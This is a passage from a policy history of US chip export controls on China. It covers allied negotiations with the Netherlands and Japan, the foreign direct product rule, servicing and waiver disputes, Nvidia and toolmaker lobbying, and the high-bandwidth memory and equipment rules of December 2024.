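The third goal resembles Sullivan's wish for a large lead, but the Dutch were more cautious about how to pursue it. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher wrote that the controls would target technologies in which the Netherlands had a "unique and leading position", and that any further restrictions should be multilateral, according to *Netherlands Previews New Chip Export Controls; Expects to Publish Before Summer* (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). An exporter with no close foreign rival loses less business to other suppliers when it stops selling. When the ministry published the rule, Schreinemacher said it had acted "on national security grounds" and wanted to give affected companies time to adapt (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023).

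Her successor, Reinette Klever, also cited security when she extended the rule to more deep ultraviolet machines. She said that technological advances had increased the risks of exporting this equipment (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024).

The Dutch and Japanese governments both denied that they were aiming at China. Schreinemacher called Dutch policy "country-neutral", and Japan's economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said of the Japanese controls, "We do not have one particular country in mind." Their reasons were partly legal, since the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document rules out measures directed against a state. The Dutch can still treat buyers differently, because they consider the destination and the user in each licence application. They can refuse a Chinese fab a machine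 that they would let a Taiwanese fab have.

Japan's economy ministry said in 2021 that it wanted the country to stay "strategically essential and strategically independent" during the technological conflict between the United States and China. Joining the controls served the first aim better than the second. Kazuto Suzuki, who studies science and technology policy at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to keep China from developing AI for military purposes, but that it was "obvious that we are following American footsteps". By his account, the government decided it could accept lost profits but not a conflict with the United States.

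### Raimondo's role and the talks of 2024

The White House led the talks that ended at Blair House. Raimondo became more important afterwards, when her Dutch and Japanese counterparts took over their side of the negotiations. One person familiar with the talks told The Wire China that she was "very willing to pressure them, threaten them" to get them to do more.

In 2021 and 2022 Raimondo was among those who wanted to secure the allies' agreement before acting, and her later pressure on them was consistent with that view. By then American companies faced restrictions that did not fully apply to their foreign competitors. She could reduce the damage either by loosening the American rules or by getting the allies to tighten theirs. In December 2024 she said she had to make sure that China could not "just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea or the Europeans".

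The allies had good reasons to resist. About half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan disagreed about which tools to restrict and which Chinese companies to cut off, and American rules went further on both.

The dispute over companies was also about law, because Washington could add a Chinese fab to its Entity List far more easily than its allies could match the step. The Netherlands has no equivalent list, and the EU generally has to use sanctions, which need unanimous consent, to restrict trade with a named organisation. Japan keeps a list of restricted users, but it concerns weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses.

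One such fab belonged to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a large Chinese maker of memory chips. According to a senior Biden official cited in *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden's chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025), Biden officials seriously considered blocking CXMT's purchases of American technology but gave up because Japan objected. The Washington Post, in an article carried by Stars and Stripes, reported that pressure from allies and American industry kept several fabs off the December 2024 list. These explanations may both be true, so it is hard to know how much leaving any one fab off the list was a concession to Japan.

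The administration also approached Germany, where Carl Zeiss makes optical parts for ASML's machines. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that senior American officials had asked Berlin to block shipments of such parts to China and found it reluctant. In July Germany added some inspection and etching equipment to its national export control list. German officials told Allen and Goldston that they did so to align with the American controls.

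An analyst familiar with the matter told the Post that the 2024 talks lasted for months and again gave China time to stockpile. The administration accepted this because, without Dutch and Japanese controls, Chinese buyers could have ordered from Dutch and Japanese companies instead.

### The threat of the foreign direct product rule

BIS could also have stopped Dutch and Japanese sales by extending the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to foreign equipment, which would have required ASML or Tokyo Electron to get an American licence. Estevez told WIRED that officials were "certainly threatening to use it if not actually using it".

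In his 2026 interview with The Wire China, he called the rule "a tool that we could use" and said the other governments knew that. But he preferred to negotiate, arguing that a blanket rule would take away the government's ability to bargain and that officials had several times persuaded allies to see a problem as the Americans did. He therefore disliked the Match Act, a bill in Congress that would apply the FDPR to chipmaking equipment.

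Estevez also said that some governments, which he did not name, were happier for the United States to invoke the rule than to negotiate, "because then they could blame us for why they weren't selling". A government that wanted good relations with both Washington and Beijing might prefer this, since it could tell China that it had no choice. The claim rests on Estevez's word alone, but if it is true, the FDPR was a weaker threat than it looked, because some of the governments under pressure would not have minded its use. The Dutch took the opposite course in public, issuing national rules and defending them on security grounds.

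The rule was also difficult to enforce without help from the governments it bypassed. Estevez said that most foreign companies were following their own countries' rules, and that if one broke the American rules, BIS would work with its government. If Washington forced allies to comply, it could therefore lose some of the cooperation it needed to enforce the controls.

Other US interests also limited the pressure on allies. Estevez recalled asking himself, "How hard can I push now without breaking something else, somewhere else?" His interviewer cited the US Seventh Fleet, which Japan hosts. Both sides had reason for restraint because Japan wanted American protection and the United States needed Japanese bases.

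In December 2024 the administration extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, the allies that had done most to adopt their own controls. South Korea got no exemption because American officials decided that it did not have equivalent controls. Its exclusion made the threat of the FDPR more credible to other countries, though the extension came less than two months before the administration left office.

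### Servicing machines already in China

Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance to stay precise enough for production. From October 2022, American engineers needed a licence to do this work for advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still do it, and the Biden administration wanted their governments to stop them.

Allen and Goldston found that the allies also controlled services connected with weapons of mass destruction but, unlike BIS, did not count support for advanced chip production as such a service. Officials told the Post that Japan and the Netherlands would have had to change their laws to match the American restriction. One senior American official said there was sometimes "no time for countries to do it, even if they were willing".

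The law was an obstacle but perhaps not the whole explanation. BIS had stretched a power meant for weapons programmes, and an allied government could have considered reading its own law in a similar way. Allen and Goldston conclude that a lack of legal powers does not fully explain the allies' reluctance over the controls as a whole.

Accounts of what the two governments conceded differ:

- Officials told the Post in December 2024 that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to stop sending specialised parts to advanced Chinese fabs if the parts contained American technology, but had not agreed to full servicing controls.
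- Two senior Biden officials told Hawkins and colleagues that the administration had a "handshake agreement" with The Hague to limit maintenance, but that the Dutch held back after Donald Trump won the 2024 election.
- Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply spare parts for them.
- Estevez said in 2026 that "We put controls on major repairs". When his interviewer asked who "we" was, he answered, "The collective people working on export controls."

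Estevez may have been referring to the ban on parts, since a major repair often needs a part that the fab cannot make. None of the accounts describes a full ban on Dutch or Japanese servicing. In early 2025 Trump's officials were again asking both countries to restrict servicing, which suggests that Biden's team had not settled the matter.

Estevez played down the gap. He thought it more important to stop major repairs than routine servicing, "which the Chinese can do on their own", and he saw an advantage in companies monitoring their equipment. But Hawkins and colleagues report that without regular maintenance, machines from ASML and others can quickly lose the precision that chipmaking requires. If Chinese technicians can do that maintenance well, the concession made little difference; otherwise, Washington failed to get one of the controls that would have affected existing Chinese fabs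 soonest.

### Waivers for Korean and Taiwanese fabs

South Korea and Taiwan posed a different problem, because their companies owned advanced fabs in China. SK Hynix and Samsung had invested more than $20 billion in 2020 and 2021 to buy or build facilities in Dalian and Xi'an. The October rule threatened to cut off these fabs, along with their Chinese-owned competitors, from American machines.

Shortly after the rule's release, BIS gave the South Korean and Taiwanese companies temporary authorisations to keep buying American equipment for these fabs for one year. The authorisations covered both tools specific to advanced chips and tools that a fab can also use for older ones. CSIS saw this as part of the policy's design, which aimed to stop Chinese-owned production of advanced chips but left room for foreign-owned production.

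The authorisations protected allied investments but could have helped China build up advanced production on its territory. Estevez said in February 2023 that the likely answer was "a cap on the levels that they can grow to in China". With flash memory, for example, BIS might stop a fab at roughly the number of layers it had already reached. He said the limit would depend on what Chinese companies were doing.

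The time limit also gave Washington influence, because companies that needed their permission renewed had a reason to cooperate, as did their governments. The companies still depended on American decisions after Biden left office. In August 2025 the Trump administration issued a rule requiring Samsung and SK Hynix to get individual licences to send equipment to their Chinese subsidiaries, and applied a similar restriction to TSMC, The Wire China reported.

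South Korea was slower than Japan or the Netherlands to adopt controls. It feared retaliation from China, which took about 60 percent of its chip exports in 2022, including chips for factories that assemble products for companies such as Apple. South Korean law also tied the country's control lists to the international regimes until August 2024, when an amendment allowed for cooperation among smaller groups of countries. As of March 2025, South Korea had not used the amendment to restrict advanced chip technology outside the international lists.

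Taiwan already had its own laws limiting what its chip industry could do in China. Since 2002 the government had reviewed chipmakers' investments there, and in 2022 it tightened protection of technology for making chips at 14 nanometres and below. It also required licences to export 12 categories of chipmaking equipment to China. Washington therefore needed less from Taiwan than from the Netherlands or Japan, apart from help enforcing the FDPR against sales by TSMC.

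### Whether the allies reached parity

Estevez maintains that the negotiations "achieved close to parity", though he told The Wire China that American companies were at some disadvantage in places. According to the magazine's 2025 history, based on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials, American rules were stricter on companies, tools and servicing.

Early outside reactions were closer to Estevez's view. In September 2023, two days after the Dutch rule took effect, Kevin Klyman, a technology policy researcher at Harvard, said in an interview that the two allies had joined the American controls "to the hilt" (Shin and Ivanova, 2023, *America and China's $574 billion chip war*). Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official, had told the Senate in February that the agreement would leave out controls on allied citizens, on named Chinese companies and on supplies for China's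 own toolmakers. He predicted that Dutch and Japanese companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

The legal comparison by Allen and Goldston bears Wolf out.

| What the government restricts | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced tools on a control list | Yes, with a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned fabs | Yes, judged case by case | Yes, reportedly without a presumption of denial |
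| Unlisted goods for advanced fabs in China | Yes | No | No |
| Sales to named Chinese chip companies | Yes, through the Entity List | No | No |
| Work by its own citizens in those fabs | Yes | No | No |
| Goods its companies make in other countries | Yes, through the FDPR | No | No |

A company can avoid a purely national export control by moving production abroad. When Japan restricted exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that European and Asian companies could keep trading with China in the same way.

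Estevez's claim is strongest for the tools on the control lists, where the Dutch and Japanese rules moved towards the American ones between 2023 and 2025. The allies may also have done more than their published rules show, since the Dutch government can refuse licences more often without announcing a change of policy. But it could do this only for goods that needed a licence. American companies faced restrictions on unlisted machines, parts and engineers' work that their competitors largely did not face. Estevez also has an interest in defending an agreement he helped negotiate.

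American toolmakers' sales to China fell sharply after October 2022, according to East Asia Forum. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that the "uniquely broad and unilateral" American restrictions also led Chinese fabs to replace American machines because the fabs no longer trusted the supply. The toolmakers made the uneven rules a central complaint in their lobbying.

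## What chip and toolmaking companies asked for and what they got

American toolmakers and chip designers both lost Chinese sales to the October 2022 rule. The toolmakers Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research had Dutch and Japanese competitors that could take their customers, but Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, AMD, was American and faced the same restrictions. Toolmakers could therefore accept a control and ask Washington to get other governments to copy it, while matching controls abroad would have helped Nvidia little. Two companies told GAO that poor coordination with other countries was a bigger problem for equipment makers than for chip designers.

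### How companies reached officials

Some companies could give input before publication through the technical advisory committee that BIS consulted on the 2022 and 2023 rules. Such committees advise BIS on technical parameters and on how a control might affect business. Any company could also submit formal comments, but because BIS issued interim final rules, a comment could usually change only a later version.

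GAO analysed BIS's summaries of 145 comments on the three main rules and interviewed several companies and trade groups. It sorted the complaints into ten categories, including cost, breadth and lack of clarity. One complaint was that two engineers could read the same passage in completely different ways. Some companies stopped exporting until they worked out what the rules allowed, so they may have lost sales that BIS never meant to block.

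Large companies could also go straight to the White House. Sullivan spoke with the leaders of many companies after the October 2022 release, two people told The Wire China.

Companies could also ask for permissions for themselves. On 1 September 2022, a day after disclosing its letter from the government, Nvidia announced that it could keep transferring the technology it needed to develop the H100 in China. It could also use its Hong Kong facility for these exports until September 2023, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. The announcement did not mention any licence for Chinese customers.

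The three toolmakers hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, a well-known Washington lobbyist, and wrote to federal agencies and members of Congress. But many members wanted tighter controls. In a review published in 2023, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting the interests of individual companies before national security. Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of a House committee on competition with China, said he was "alarmed" that some chief executives still wanted weaker controls (Leonard and King, 2023, *Chipmaker CEOs head to Washington to fight restrictions on selling to China*).

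### Two ways of lobbying

The toolmakers argued that American restrictions were stifling their ability to compete with foreign rivals. One person familiar with their discussions told The Wire China that they had played "a very smart game" by cooperating up to a point and convincing many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible. The person thought this had let them keep doing "a ton of business in China" and that allowing it may have been a mistake. Applied Materials and KLA declined to comment, and Lam Research and Mehlman did not respond.

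Their argument fit the way officials were drafting the rule. Experts from four departments were already reviewing American tools to find those with no Japanese or Dutch equivalent, and toolmakers knew best which foreign machines they competed against.

A former senior Commerce official told the magazine that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn". The official thought Nvidia might have had a better chance of influencing where the line went if it had taken a different approach. Five people said that in private meetings, Nvidia's representatives often dismissed supporters of the controls as dumb or uninformed.

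Nvidia described its position differently, telling The Wire China in a 2025 statement that commercial chip sales were no more of a security threat than sales of uncontrolled products such as jetliners and pickup trucks. That fits the official's recollection, because it leaves little reason to restrict commercial chips at all. But in October 2023 Tim Teter, the company's general counsel, made a narrower argument that could still allow some controls. He told The New York Times that further restrictions risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors" (*Big chipmakers are lobbying to protect their China business*, carried by Communications Today).

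Nvidia also adapted quickly to the limits it opposed. In its first filing about the August 2022 letter, it said it was trying to meet Chinese customers' needs with products that did not require a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. It then redesigned its chips to fit the October rule. A company can oppose a limit in meetings while designing products for it, so this does not disprove the official's claim that Nvidia wanted no limit. But that claim comes from one anonymous person on the government's side of the meetings.

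### The chief executives' visit in July 2023

By July 2023 the administration was preparing to restrict the redesigned chips. On 17 July the chief executives of Nvidia (Jensen Huang), Intel (Pat Gelsinger) and Qualcomm (Cristiano Amon) met senior officials in Washington. Blinken, Raimondo, Sullivan and Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council, took part, according to The Business Standard's *Chip companies, top US officials discuss China policy*.

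Each company had its own business to protect. Nvidia could lose its chip sales in China. Both Nvidia and Intel sold to subsidiaries of Inspur, a Chinese conglomerate with military ties. Qualcomm had a special permit to supply Huawei with chips for 4G phones.

The executives asked the administration to study the effects of the existing controls and to pause before adding more, according to Bloomberg's *Chip CEOs Urge US to Study Impact of China Curbs* (2023). Leonard and King reported that the executives did not expect to stop every new restriction. But the White House was trying to improve relations with Beijing, and the executives saw a chance to argue that new controls would hinder that effort.

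Gelsinger also argued that the controls would work against another Biden policy, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided more than $50 billion to support the American chip industry. He told officials that without Chinese orders there would be much less need for the large factory complex Intel was planning in Ohio. "If I have 20% or 30% less market, I need to build less factories," he said at the Aspen Security Forum that week. Some lawmakers and security experts found it distasteful for companies to challenge the White House so soon after Congress had subsidised them.

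Huang said that limits on some Nvidia chips had merely made alternatives more popular. The executives also argued that the controls had barely slowed Chinese customers down, because they made up for the weaker permitted chips by buying more of them and using good software. This argument was risky for a company asking for a pause, since an official might conclude from it that the limits were too loose. BIS gave much the same reason when it tightened them in October.

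Officials made no commitments at the meetings. Four days later at Aspen, Sullivan said he agreed with the executives on the need for a "small yard, high fence" but said the administration was already following that approach. He said the "vast majority" of sales of American-designed chips to China had continued, and he promised "deep consultation with our private sector" before any further restrictions.

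TechCentral's *US chip lobby presses Biden over China curbs* (2023) reported that on the day of the meetings, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, called on the administration to "refrain from further restrictions". No member objected when the association drafted its statement, but several later said it had made them uneasy because the administration had supported the CHIPS Act.

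The companies also approached people outside government. The three executives talked to Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who funds the Special Competitive Studies Project, and Huang met the leaders of CSIS and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. Four people told the Times that word had spread that Nvidia was questioning the research of Gregory Allen at CSIS. Several people, including Jason Matheny, by then president of RAND, called CSIS to say they feared Nvidia was trying to sideline Allen. CSIS's chief executive, John Hamre, assured them that companies could not influence personnel decisions. Teter said Nvidia had never taken issue with Allen's work. Nvidia eventually gave CSIS $65,000, less than 1 percent of the think tank's annual donations.

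### Lost revenue and research

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) stated the industry's case most fully in its comments to BIS on the October 2023 rule. It wrote that American companies must invest heavily in designing and making chips to stay ahead, and that they fund this investment from sales, more than 80 percent of which are abroad. China accounted for 35 percent of American chip sales in 2022. If companies lose that revenue, the association argued, they will have less to spend on research and their foreign competitors will catch up. It quoted a December 2023 Commerce Department report, which acknowledged that export controls "may reduce" the funds available for corporate research.

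Sullivan answered by pointing to Nvidia, which objected in 2022 that it would lose a lot of money if it could not sell the A100 and H100 to China. Its market value was then below $400 billion, he told The Verge, and three years later it was several trillion because demand elsewhere was so great. He expected the same to hold for American toolmakers.

Nvidia shows that a company can lose part of the Chinese market without becoming weaker, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the industry because few companies had a product in such demand during the AI boom. Intel had no such surge in demand when Gelsinger made his argument about Ohio. A toolmaker that loses Chinese orders to a Japanese company may also face a richer competitor in other markets.

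When The Wire China put the revenue argument to Estevez in 2026, he replied with a quote from Raimondo, "Democracy is good for business", which barely addressed research budgets. But in the same interview he partly accepted the industry's reasoning. He had considered automatically restricting the affiliates of companies on the Entity List but decided against it. Some affiliates were harmless, he said, and losing the revenue from sales to them "may be countervailing to your national security". He also wanted to make compliance simpler for exporters.

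### Dependence and foreign rivals

The association's second argument was that overly broad controls would help Chinese suppliers grow, which is more a case for narrow controls than for none. In its account, a company trying to catch up usually starts with modest investments in cheap, less advanced products. The most advanced products keep improving, and the market for them is too small to repay the cost of catching up. If Washington also restricts less advanced products, Chinese suppliers gain a much larger market, which can justify far more investment.

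As evidence, the association cited a market analysis showing that local manufacturers won 47.25 percent of equipment tenders by Chinese contract chipmakers between January and August 2023. The association partly blamed the servicing ban, which it said had pushed factories that made older chips to replace American machines. Without an earlier figure for comparison, the percentage does not show how much of this business the controls had created.

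Estevez called the idea of keeping China dependent "specious". He said China's usual method was to learn a technology, undercut competitors and then take over the market, so American companies could sell there only until Chinese ones were ready. He also rejected the argument that Washington gains if Chinese developers build on American hardware, saying that if the model running on American chips is Chinese, "it's a Chinese stack at that point".

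Estevez did not accept that the controls had changed China's course. He was addressing China's goals, but the association was asking how quickly Chinese companies could reach them, which depends partly on how many customers those companies have.

The association said that because allied countries had looser rules, the market open to American companies had shrunk while the market open to foreign competitors was growing. It said some foreign customers whom the rules did not affect were also avoiding American parts, for fear that these might bring their own products under American jurisdiction. The association called this "designing out" American technology.

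Officials largely agreed that uneven rules were a problem, which is why they negotiated for so long with the Dutch and Japanese. But they disagreed with the association about how broad the rules were. The association wrote that the "small yard" was growing "ever broader". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan replied to similar criticism that China could still buy many kinds of chips for gaming, electronics and other commercial uses. In October 2024, he had said that returning to the Cold War model of almost no trade between rivals would be a mistake, according to Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024). However, knowing what is still legal may not reassure a buyer who worries about the next rule.

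### What happened to sales

Five days after BIS released the October 2022 rule, Applied Materials (2022) estimated that it would lose about $400 million in sales that quarter, plus or minus $150 million. It lowered its sales forecast by less than that, from $6.65 billion to about $6.4 billion, because supply chain improvements made up part of the loss. Taipei Times (2022) reported that actual sales were $6.75 billion, 10 percent more than a year earlier. The company expected a similar loss from the rule the next quarter but forecast sales of about $6.7 billion.

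Applied's results show that a toolmaker could lose hundreds of millions of dollars of Chinese business in a quarter and keep growing. The estimate could still have been right, since Applied might have sold even more without the rule. American toolmakers as a group continued to do "a ton of business" in China, according to the account given to The Wire China. The rules still let them sell many tools for making older chips.

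Nvidia first estimated that the August 2022 letter put $400 million of potential Chinese sales at risk in one quarter. In November 2023, after BIS had restricted its redesigned chips, the company warned that sales to China and other affected countries would "decline significantly" but said growth elsewhere would more than make up for it, according to Fortune (2023). By early 2024, China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue had fallen from as much as a quarter to a mid-single-digit percentage, Fortune (2024) reported. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said the government had not granted Nvidia a licence to ship any restricted products to China. The company had begun shipping alternatives that did not need one.

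Over a longer period the figures look very different. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, while its share of total revenue fell from 21 to 13 percent, according to The Wire China. For both to be true, the company's total revenue must have grown nearly fivefold:

3 × 21 ÷ 13 = 4.8

The fall in China's share depends on how Nvidia counts its customers. In 2025 Nvidia began assigning revenue to the country where a customer has its headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years in the same way. By this method, customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $25.0 billion, or 19 percent of revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025, compared with $12.3 billion, or 20 percent, the year before. Under the old method, China's share in the later year was 13 percent, or about $17 billion. The new figures probably include purchases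 that Chinese companies made through other countries, although Nvidia cautions that a customer's chips may not end up in the country where it has its headquarters.

Nvidia's recalculated figures do not go back to 2022, so they cannot show how far China's share fell after the first controls. They also cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming chips. By either method, Nvidia earned much more from China in 2024 than before the controls, but neither measures how many H100s it could have sold there.

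### What BIS changed after companies complained

In 2023 and 2024, BIS created three licence exceptions, which let companies make certain sales without applying for a licence. GAO lists them among the bureau's responses to the problems companies had raised.

| Exception | Year | What it lets companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Notified Advanced Computing | 2023 | Sell some less powerful AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, after a review of up to 25 days |
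| Advanced Computing Authorized | 2024 | Sell certain chips not meant for data centres to some other countries, without notifying BIS |
| Implemented Export Controls | 2024 | Send certain goods, including chipmaking equipment, to countries with equivalent controls |

Companies had filed 66 applications under the first exception by the time GAO reported in December 2024. The association had complained that the exception was "effectively a new license requirement" because sellers still had to ask before shipping. BIS published the rule before deciding how departments would review the notices or settle disagreements about them. The association wanted a single review of each product and its buyer, after which the company might only have to report its sales once a year.

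The second exception let companies sell some chips without giving notice, but not to China or to buyers headquartered there. None of the three allowed Nvidia to sell China the H100 or the redesigned chips that BIS had restricted in 2023.

Companies did better when they asked for clearer rules. The new performance formula and the clarification about routers followed comments, and BIS also published answers to common questions. Some companies told GAO that BIS had become better at dealing with unclear rules. Companies did not persuade BIS to publish drafts and take comments before a rule took effect, and BIS officials said they might keep using interim final rules. In November 2023, Raimondo announced that Commerce would bring back an advisory subcommittee on export controls to hear from industry.

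The association also asked for equal treatment among American companies. If BIS licensed one company's product, the association wanted the bureau to speed up licences for competitors' comparable products. It proposed a public register of the kinds of products that had received licences, since companies could otherwise learn what BIS would approve only through market research and rumour.

### How much the lobbying mattered

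Two people familiar with the process told the Times that the companies' campaign had helped delay the 2023 rules and had narrowed the list of changes under consideration. The dates are consistent with a delay, since Leonard and King reported in July that the administration would release the new restrictions in the coming weeks, but BIS didn't release them until 17 October.

But lobbying was only one possible cause. Officials spent months arguing over the chip threshold, BIS was rewriting its performance formula, and the new rules had to reflect the talks with Japan and the Netherlands. A Commerce spokesperson told the Times that the department carefully designed the timing and scope of its controls "to have the maximum impact".

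It is just as hard to tell whether the toolmakers did better than Nvidia because they lobbied better. Officials already had a reason to spare American tools with close foreign substitutes, but no such reason to spare the H100, so the toolmakers might have done better even with the same lobbying.

Raimondo reportedly proposed letting Nvidia keep selling a chip like the A800, which would have given the company part of what it wanted. But she had been urging caution since late 2021, well before the chief executives came to Washington, so it is also unclear whether Nvidia persuaded her, strengthened a view she already held or made no difference. Nvidia's later revenue does not resolve this, because most of the growth came from customers outside China. Drafts of the rule from before and after the July meetings could show what officials removed, though not necessarily why.

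## The disputed rules of December 2024 and January 2025

BIS issued four more chip rules in the Biden administration's last seven weeks. Two came out on 2 December 2024 and restricted the memory and machines that Chinese companies needed to make their own AI chips. In January 2025, one rule tightened the checks on contract chipmakers and another set conditions for selling AI chips almost anywhere in the world. Critics mainly objected that the December rules covered too little and the worldwide rule too much.

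### High-bandwidth memory

The earlier rules restricted finished AI chips and the machines that make advanced ones, but China could still buy most of the memory that an AI chip needs. Huawei could design a processor for its Ascend line of AI chips, have SMIC make it and buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from abroad. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the HBM market. Samsung was Huawei's most important HBM supplier, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, Gregory Allen's CSIS analysis of the December rules.

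A processor sits idle whenever its memory delivers data too slowly, which is expensive in a data centre with thousands of chips. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, discussing the new rules with Allen in *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024), estimated that HBM accounts for roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip and said that China took about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM sales. Ben Buchanan, who had not worked on the rule, said at CSIS a week after its release that HBM was already becoming important to AI chips in 2022 and had since become vital.

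BIS based the new limit on how much data a memory stack can move for its size:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

Exporters needed a licence to send China any stack with a density above 2. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that figure, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). As in its 2023 chip rule, BIS used density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted part with several smaller ones. A licence exception allowed some sales below 3.3. CSIS explained that this let China keep buying HBM2, introduced in 2016, but only directly from the seller and not for use in AI chips. The FDPR applied the limit to Samsung and SK Hynix because both used American machines.

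The control covered HBM only as a separate product. Once a manufacturer packaged it with a processor, BIS judged the finished chip by its total processing performance and performance density. Nvidia could therefore keep selling China the H20, which includes HBM, while Huawei lost legal access to similar memory for its own chips.

Sellers had until 31 December to comply. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, expected planes full of HBM to fly to China over the holidays. Patel thought the delay was meant to help suppliers deal with their stock of older HBM2E, which Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted. The delay also gave Chinese buyers notice, which BIS had tried to deny them in 2022.

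### How a single chip brings a machine under American rules

The package also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). BIS aimed many of the additions at multipatterning, which means exposing a single layer repeatedly. SMIC relied on this technique to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei without extreme ultraviolet machines.

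To reach equipment made abroad, BIS extended the FDPR by one step. The extension works like this:

1. A fab in Taiwan uses an American machine to make an ordinary control chip.
2. A company in Malaysia builds that chip into an etching machine.
3. The company knows, or has reason to know, that the machine is going to a restricted destination or buyer in China.
4. The company needs an American licence to ship the machine, even if nothing else in it is American.

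The 2020 rule on Huawei had covered the chip in the first step. The December rule covered the machine that contained it.

Exporters would struggle to trace how every chip in a machine was made, so BIS presumed that any chip had been made with at least one American tool. It based this on a study of supply chain data, which found that such tools were very common in fabs. If a listed type of machine contained even one chip, the exporter had to treat this as a "red flag" and resolve it before shipping. Under a related change, any amount of American chip content was enough to bring these machines under US rules. CSIS pointed out that the logic could conceivably extend to every chipmaking machine, including a Chinese one with only Chinese chips.

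BIS wrote two versions of the rule. One covered the most advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covered a much longer list of machines, including some that can also make older chips, but only if they were for an organisation that BIS had marked with a new footnote on the Entity List. BIS marked 16 organisations, nine new to the Entity List and seven already on it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024).

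The US government did not expect Chinese toolmakers to obey the December rule. The rule mattered more for American companies that had moved production abroad. Patel said that Lam Research had greatly expanded production in Malaysia, and that Applied Materials and KLA had done the same in Singapore. Under the rule, a company making machines in those countries could no longer argue that they had too little American content to need a licence.

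The exemption the allies had negotiated depended largely on where a shipment came from. Tokyo Electron could ship from Japan under Japanese rules, but its shipments from Malaysia came under the American rule. BIS exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most other EU members, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. The arrangement gave Dutch and Japanese companies less reason to move production abroad, which suited their governments. In early 2024, ASML had threatened to leave the Netherlands.

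Officials told CSIS they hoped the exemption would encourage South Korea to adopt similar controls. CSIS thought Seoul might instead be content to stay under the American rule, because China would then be less likely to blame South Korea. That fits Estevez's claim that some governments would rather have the United States impose a control than agree to one themselves.

BIS also gave American toolmakers some chance of keeping customers that might otherwise buy from an exempt Japanese rival. When a foreign machine did the same job and did not need a licence under the new Entity List rule, BIS would generally decide case by case whether to let an American company supply the marked organisations.

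### The fabs that BIS did not list

BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment companies. It said ten of them posed a significant risk of helping Huawei. But the list did not include the memory maker CXMT, several newer SMIC fabs or many of Huawei's own plants.

CXMT was the most surprising omission. Patel described it as Applied Materials' largest Chinese customer and said one of its subsidiaries was about a year from producing HBM. Allen called the decision "baffling" because the United States had just stopped China from buying foreign HBM but had spared the Chinese company best placed to replace it. The most specific explanation available is Japan's objection, which a senior Biden official later described.

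The 2022 rule's 18-nanometre threshold for working memory still limited what CXMT could buy for its fabs. Patel said that CXMT's 17-nanometre technology broke this limit and that the company relabelled it as 18.5. In December BIS replaced this half-pitch test with two physical measurements. A memory chip now counted as advanced if each cell was smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if the chip stored more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

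A company cannot change either figure by renaming its technology. BIS wrote that it meant to prevent future workarounds without changing the controls' current impact. But if Patel was right, CXMT had already used a workaround, and suppliers had been selling it machines in the meantime.

SMIC had been on the Entity List since 2020, but the listing did not cover fabs built later. Those fabs could still receive American technology that no other rule restricted, according to the Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes. SMIC said the new fabs made chips at 28 nanometres and above, which the policy was not supposed to restrict. Critics doubted this, partly because SMIC had linked restricted and unrestricted fabs with bridges that could carry wafers between them.

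In its new guidance, BIS required exporters to treat a building as advanced if it was physically connected, for example by a bridge, to one that made advanced chips, unless they could demonstrate otherwise. BIS also warned them about new customers whose senior managers also worked for a company on the Entity List, or who asked for parts designed for such a company. These warnings addressed a real problem, since industry sources had told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others used networks of shell companies to deceive American suppliers. But BIS left much of the work of investigating customers to exporters, who stood to earn money from the sales.

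Patel said that more than half of Huawei's chip plants remained unlisted. Welch and Schneider quote an American official who told the Financial Times that the controls focused on advanced production. Another person told the newspaper that some of the plants had not started operating, so it was unclear what they would make.

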